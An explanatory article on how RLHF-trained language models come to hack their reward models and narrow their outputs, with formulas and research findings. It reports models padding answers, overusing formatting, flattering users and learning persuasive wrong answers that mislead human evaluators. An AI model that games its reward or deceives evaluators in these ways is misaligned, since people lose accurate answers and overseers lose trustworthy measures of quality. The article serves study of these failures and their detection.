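# Reward hacking and mode collapse in language models trained with human feedback: how they arise and how to detect them early

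## What are RLHF, reward hacking and mode collapse?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its responses. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that earn high rewards become more likely. Nobody can write a formula for a chatbot's reward, because no code captures what makes an explanation clear or a joke welcome. RLHF instead trains a second network to predict which of two responses a person would choose, and uses that network's output as the reward. The language model may then earn high rewards in ways that people do not value, which is called reward hacking. Its responses may also narrow to a few of the many kinds that would have been suitable, which is called mode collapse.

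Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that is still being updated, describes RLHF as one stage of today's post-training, which also includes imitation of good examples and training on problems that a program can check.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might produce more questions about capitals. So the first step was supervised fine-tuning. A team of about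 40 contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.

Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train the reward model, a language model whose final layer they had replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response.

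The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody read the responses as part of this loop. Developers can collect comparisons of the newest responses and train a new reward model on them, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore had to score kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

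Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but the model's training target was only a rough measure of human preferences. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had not contributed to their training data with 69.6% accuracy.

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. True quality is what the developers want from a response. They can't measure it directly, so they estimate it by asking people or using a separate evaluator. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

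### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. If the first response scores one point more than the second, the probability that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices labellers made.

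A reward model predicts which of two responses to a prompt a person will prefer using only the difference between their rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to that prompt changes none of these predictions, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the height of a model's reward curve doesn't show how good the model is.

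### The training objective

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D$ is the collection of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts drawn from $D$ and responses sampled from the policy, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term is a penalty for drift from the reference model. Developers choose $\beta$, a positive number that sets the strength of this penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ten units of drift cancel out one point of reward.

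The unit is the nat, and the measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence compares each response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over responses from the policy, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

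Entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$, measures how spread out a single distribution is. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with a probability of 25% under the reference model. The reference model's entropy is $\log 4$, about 1.39 nats. A policy that always gives the same one of the four has an entropy of zero and a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the reference model, so in this example the loss of entropy equals the KL divergence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out the exact relation between the two measures, in which the negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus a term for how probable its responses are under the reference model. The KL penalty therefore favours policies that spread their probability across responses as well as those that stay close to the reference model.

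But the second term of that identity matters, because a policy can move far from the reference model without narrowing. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and training reverses them. The entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 1.76 nats.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety. The same coefficient, $\beta$, controls both effects, and a value large enough for one purpose may not be large enough for the other.

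### Ways of pursuing the reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, samples responses from the policy and makes those that scored better than expected more likely. A separate network, the critic, estimates the expected score, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have an advantage of −0.58.

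Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Relative to the reference model, it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, prove that it pursues the same objective as RLHF. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that methods like DPO still overoptimise. With DPO, developers also have no separate reward score to monitor.

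Best-of-n sampling raises reward without training the policy. It samples n responses, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The distribution of selected responses is usually much closer to the reference model's distribution than that of a policy trained with PPO.

With verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model, such as a unit test that runs the code or a script that compares the final answer with a known solution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train reasoning models. An authoritative tone can't help code pass a unit test, but the check is narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it rewards the answer regardless of the reasoning, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can score as well as a sound derivation. Developers also combine the two kinds of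 reward. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 used both checkable problems and reward models of human preference.

### Reward hacking

All such scores are subject to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law is more often quoted in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, and training applies the pressure. Reward hacking usually means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality or that damage it, as when a model pads its answers because labellers tended to choose longer ones.

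Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

that is, if the proxy ever ranks two policies the wrong way round. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, the pair is hackable: cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner is worse off. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy while being worse for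 the owner.

Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may act at random, as language models do when they sample, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant or the two rank all policies identically. A reward model that agrees with people on 70% of comparisons will not meet that standard. But Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any misranked pair of policies, including policies that training would never reach, and a hackable reward is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking".

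*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a test closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, which in RLHF would be the reference model, and requires the proxy to correlate with true reward on that policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition. Under it, a model can gain true reward and then lose most of that gain while its proxy score keeps rising, and this does not count as hacking as long as true reward stays above its starting level.

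Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which more proxy reward brings lower true quality. It is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted network has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones, even though both are scored by the same measure. Lambert's *Lecture 9* explains that an overoptimised policy really does improve at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. Developers usually guard against overfitting by testing on held-back prompts, but this won't reveal overoptimisation if the same reward model, with the same mistakes, grades those prompts.

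### Mode collapse, and why it needs its own alarm

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on a few kinds of response although many would be acceptable. A better reward model would not prevent it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if training maximises only expected reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues grant that a single best response may be enough for a translation or a summary, but they argue that a collapsed model no longer shows how uncertain it is, and that methods which compare many samples to find a good answer stop helping because the samples are all alike.

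Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model and asks each one 100 times for a bakery's name and slogan. The reward model scores flattering responses too highly. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Typical response | Proxy reward | Human rating (of 10) | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks, stays varied | A new name each time, buried in praise of the baker's vision | 3.0 | 4 | 60 |
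| Narrows, stays good | "Crumb & Co." with an apt slogan | 3.0 | 8 | 2 |
| Hacks and narrows | "Crumb & Co.", buried in the same praise | 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Does neither | A new name each time, with an apt slogan | 3.0 | 8 | 60 |

The reward is the same in every row, so the training curve doesn't distinguish them. Human ratings reveal the flattery, but they miss the problem with a model that names every bakery Crumb & Co., because each rating covers one response and the name is good when judged alone. Counting the names reveals the repetition but doesn't detect varied flattery.

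A model's outputs can become less varied while staying good. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified learner that chooses among several correct answers and a wrong one. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, and with small enough updates, the probability of the wrong answer falls to zero and a single correct answer ends up with all the probability. That learner would get a perfect score on every quality check, so those checks would not reveal the lost variety.

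A rise in KL divergence is not enough to identify reward hacking or mode collapse, because KL divergence rises with any change in behaviour, including the changes that developers wanted. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that entropy can also fall simply because a model has become more accurate. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers to a question, and two of them are right. If training moves all the probability onto the two right answers in equal shares, entropy drops from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, although the model has lost only wrong answers.

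Reward hacking and mode collapse often occur together, and Korbak and colleagues say that reward hacking makes collapse worse. A single alarm for both might therefore go off at the right time fairly often. But developers could not tell from it whether to repair the reward model or to change a training objective that would narrow the responses even with a perfect reward model.

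## What mistakes in a reward model do policies exploit?

Researchers have closely studied four errors in reward models. The models can give too much credit for length, formatting, agreement with the user, and arguments that are persuasive but wrong. A policy trained on a reward model with one of these errors tends to produce more of what the model over-rewards.

### How errors get into a reward model

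Some errors begin with the habits of the people who compare responses. In a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people judging whether programs were correct wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and did not try complex inputs such as large numbers, so they would approve a program that fails only on large numbers. Annotators may also share a user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses, because that person tends to choose responses that match their own beliefs.

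Other errors arise even when every label is sensible. Thorough answers are usually longer than careless ones, so longer answers win more comparisons, and a reward model trained on them may learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer response was preferred in three datasets. It was preferred in 56% of comparisons from WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to general questions), 60% from the technical forum Stack Exchange (judged by upvotes) and 63% from RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences).

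The reward models depended on length more than those modest percentages would suggest. Among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison through training. For most comparisons, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. The gap grew large mainly when the longer response was the preferred one. When the model scored the wrong response much higher, that response was usually the longer one. The model had learned length, an easy feature to learn, at the expense of subtler qualities.

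Reward models also make mistakes on responses unlike those that annotators compared. If the comparisons cover only answers of 50 to 300 words, they provide no evidence about answers of 1,000 words. A reward model that has learned that longer is better will still score those answers highly. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that few comparisons cover, where superficial features dominate the reward.

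### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to an answer's score for every extra 100 words, regardless of their content. Adding 200 words of padding then raises the score by 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that people prefer the padded answer to the original is $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 65%.

A policy trained on it may pad far more than 65% of its answers. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has the form

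$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a reward advantage of 0.6 multiplies the odds of a padded answer by $e^{0.6/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model pads 10% of its answers and the two kinds of answer otherwise score the same. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy pads 17% of them. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the multiplier is about 400, and the best policy pads 98%. Best-of-n has a similar effect: among 16 samples from the reference model, the chance of at least one padded answer is 81%, and whenever there is one, it wins.

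Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, and let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that have it. Training to the optimum changes that share by

$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{m_1-m_0}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with the feature, $m_0$ is the average over responses without it, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. The feature spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under weak optimisation, this usually means that responses with the feature have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few extreme responses can decide the outcome, and a feature with a lower average reward can spread. The change is close to zero if the reference model almost never produces the feature, or almost always does. Real training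 only approximates this optimum, so the formula is better at giving the direction of a change than its size.

Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain all such failures. A reward model compresses many qualities, including truthfulness, tone and safety, into a single number, so very different responses can receive the same score. Training then searches for high scores, and adding bold type to an answer is easier than making it correct. The hypothesis also holds that the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other during training and settle into shared blind spots. The padding example involves only compression and search. The experiments described below kept the reward model fixed during each run, so they don't test mutual adaptation.

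### Length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO on each of three datasets. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT estimate rests on few comparisons, because few answers after training were as short as the old ones. When they repeated the run with a stronger KL penalty that kept the average length at 120 tokens, the share was still only 15%.

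Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for length-only training and 63% for ordinary PPO. Any bias the judges may have towards long answers can't fully explain these results. They preferred the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy could only gain length by writing more descriptively.

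Removing the length imbalance from the comparisons had mixed results. On Stack Exchange, a reward model trained on balanced data led to answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so most of what the original reward model had learned about people's choices seems to have been tied to length.

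This exploit appears in training records as average length and reward rising together on the same kinds of prompt, while reward barely rises among answers of similar length. The percentages come from small models trained in 2023 and may not hold for current ones, but a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues still describes exploiting surface features such as length and formatting as the most common form of reward hacking.

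### Formatting

Bold type and lists often appear in careful answers, and annotators tend to choose responses that contain them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the formatting itself earns reward. For each formatting pattern, they took 200 responses containing it and removed only the pattern. An unbiased evaluator should favour the formatted version in about half of these pairs.

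| Evaluator | Bold wins | List wins | Emoji wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX after training to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |

The reward model FsfairX gave the version with bold type a higher score in nearly every pair. Further training against other biases reduced its preference for bold type but increased its preference for lists. A policy trained on FsfairX would have no incentive to add emojis, but adding them would improve its ratings if GPT-4 Turbo were the judge. In data on human choices, Zhang and colleagues found a preference for bold type and lists but none for emojis.

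A reward model can learn such a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues first trained one on about 71,600 comparisons in which no response contained the pattern, and it favoured lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added comparisons in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, around 100 comparisons, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it was 77.5%. Adding the same share of comparisons that favoured bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A few annotators who strongly prefer lists could plausibly contribute that many comparisons to a dataset this size.

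The policy then learned the same bias. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, ranked them with a reward model and trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of each five. The starting model already used bold type and lists heavily, and it used them more after training with any of the four reward models they tried. These included the one whose training data contained no examples of either pattern, so filtering the comparisons did not prevent the increase.

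Developers can spot this exploit by counting how many responses contain lists or bold type at each checkpoint and looking for increases on prompts that call for a sentence or two. Quality ratings may not help, since Zhang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 chose an answer with worse content because of its formatting. Developers can also run paired tests like these on a reward model before training a policy with it.

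### Agreement with the user

In this research, sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked factual questions and replied to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it.

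To find the cause, the researchers examined 15,000 of the human comparisons Anthropic had used to train its models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and it made a response more likely to be chosen, other things being equal. The effect was small, as no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

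Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. People who compared the same kinds of response generally chose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

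Optimising against a preference model sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's preferences and repeated users' errors. Using the same preference model for best-of-n selection of another model's responses reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't have been its only source.

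The 2026 experiments by Shapira and colleagues may help explain these mixed results. The researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n to responses sampled normally from a language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Average sycophancy can therefore stay flat, or even fall, while the model becomes more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

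The direction of the bias is also hard to infer from how often annotators prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair, and 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement is favored in most pairs, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.2 in the first nine kinds and −4.6 in the tenth, for an average of −0.28. A reward model that fitted these choices would give corrections the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the formula fits people's choices, this average determines the sign of the reward gap, not the number of pairs in which agreement is favored.

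In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly available checkpoints from five model families to find the training stage at which sycophancy appears. Base models, which have had no post-training, rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained model sometimes did. If the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so this result alone does not show that the reward model is responsible.

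Developers can test for sycophancy by checking whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects without giving an argument, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. Users noticed sycophancy without any test in 2025, when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Annotators who can't tell whether an answer is right may choose the one that sounds right. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when models are trained on such choices. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve coding problems. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments against them.

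The story-question experiments used two learned reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. The programming reward was an automatic check with two simple unit tests, chosen to imitate how people test programs. After PPO training, 35 evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

Correctness barely improved, but approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the story questions and by 14.3 points on programming. To check whether the wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions the models got wrong both before and after training. The share of these answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first story reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. The evaluators spent slightly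 longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument to score, so they couldn't check the argument's claims about the story.

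Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas it had fallen in their reproduction of the original setup. Access to the story therefore accounts for much of the difference, but the other changes mattered too.

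Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators often work without the full facts. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, so their work does not overturn the measured rise in approval of wrong answers. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence for the narrower claim that training favours persuasion when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Sharma and colleagues' results also support this claim, since agreement with a misconception did best where the truth was hardest to recognise.

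The trained models' arguments contained invented quotations and statistics. They were also more consistent than the earlier models' arguments, which sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%. These signs are easy to miss without a known answer to check against. But someone without expertise could notice that the trained policy in Chandna and colleagues' reproduction chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

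### When longer or more agreeable answers are better

An increase in length or agreement does not prove reward hacking. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative, and on Stack Exchange about half of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. Such a comparison can also exclude real improvements, such as when answers get longer because the model has learned to include a necessary warning.

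A better test is to delete the added text and see whether anything useful is lost. In the earlier example, a reward model gave 0.6 extra reward for 200 extra words. If readers can do as much with the short version as with the long one, the extra reward was unjustified. If the deleted words included a warning that two medicines are dangerous together, some or all of it was justified. The people judging this need enough time and information to check the content, or they may favour the longer answer for the same reasons the original annotators did.

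The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' formatting test. A win rate above 50% is an error only if the formatting did not help, and numbered steps, for example, make a recipe easier to follow. But FsfairX favoured bold type in 95.5% of pairs across many different prompts, and bold type is unlikely to have improved nearly all of those responses.

Researchers can test for sycophancy by changing the user's stated belief while keeping the question the same. Sharma and colleagues compared answers when the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or gave no opinion. Agreeing with a correct user is just being right, so the evidence of sycophancy is the loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion. Changing an answer can be reasonable if the user is likely to know better, so Yao and colleagues varied who made a claim, how reliable that person was said to be and how strongly they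 made it. They separately measured how firmly the model had held its answer. A model that weighs evidence should give up a firmly held answer less readily than a weakly held one, but most of the post-trained models did not when the objection named an alternative answer.

These tests work for questions with known answers, but users also ask for opinions, encouragement and advice. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that researchers struggle to separate it from related concepts and don't study how people perceive the responses. Readers may disagree about whether a kind reply to someone's first poem is flattery or good manners, and comparing the reply with a correct answer can't settle the question.

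## Why does quality fall while the reward keeps rising?

A policy that exploits its reward model's mistakes usually gets better before it gets worse. Among the responses a reference model commonly gives, those with higher scores tend to be better, so the early gains in reward are mostly real. Bad responses with very high scores are rare at first, and they matter only once optimisation is strong enough to make the policy produce them regularly.

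Suppose 90% of a reference model's responses are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and a score of 0. Another 9% are good, with a quality of 1 and a score of 1. The last 1% are bad but impressive: their quality is −1, and the reward model gives them a score of 2. Best-of-n then produces these averages:

| Samples (n) | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
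| 20 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1.63 | −0.27 |
| 300 | 1.95 | −0.90 |

Ten samples usually include a good response and seldom include a bad one that looks impressive, but a hundred samples include such a bad response 63% of the time.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern in language models. Paying people to rate responses throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as true quality.

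The researchers scored pairs of responses with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against these proxies, with either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during optimisation. A score of zero is the starting policy's average, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

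Under both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But single prompts don't follow the average curve closely. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

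The pothole answer also shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. The gold and proxy models also used the same kind of network and may share some mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake loses no gold score, so in practice true quality could start to fall earlier than the gold score did.

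### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning, it was this one:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier peak.

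The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive it, we rank all possible responses by score and let $u$ be the fraction that score no higher than a given response. For ordinary samples, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, $u$ has probability density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen responses. It grows slowly, from 1.4 nats at $n = 10$ to 3.6 at $n = 100$ and 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$.

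For best-of-n with invented coefficients $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2$, with a gain of 1.0. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about n = 147. Quality returns to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$. The curve peaks at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1=1.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. Quality returns to its starting level at $\log d=2.5$, a KL divergence of about 148. The coefficients are only meant to show where each curve turns, so the two gains can't be used to judge which method is better.

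The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it also fit a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so developers can't use these formulas to work out true quality from the reward curve.

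### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the fall and led to better policies. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the models grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. They could therefore predict the peak gold score from the reward model's size.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave the same gold score as training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better one.

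Policy size mattered less than might be expected. The researchers tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

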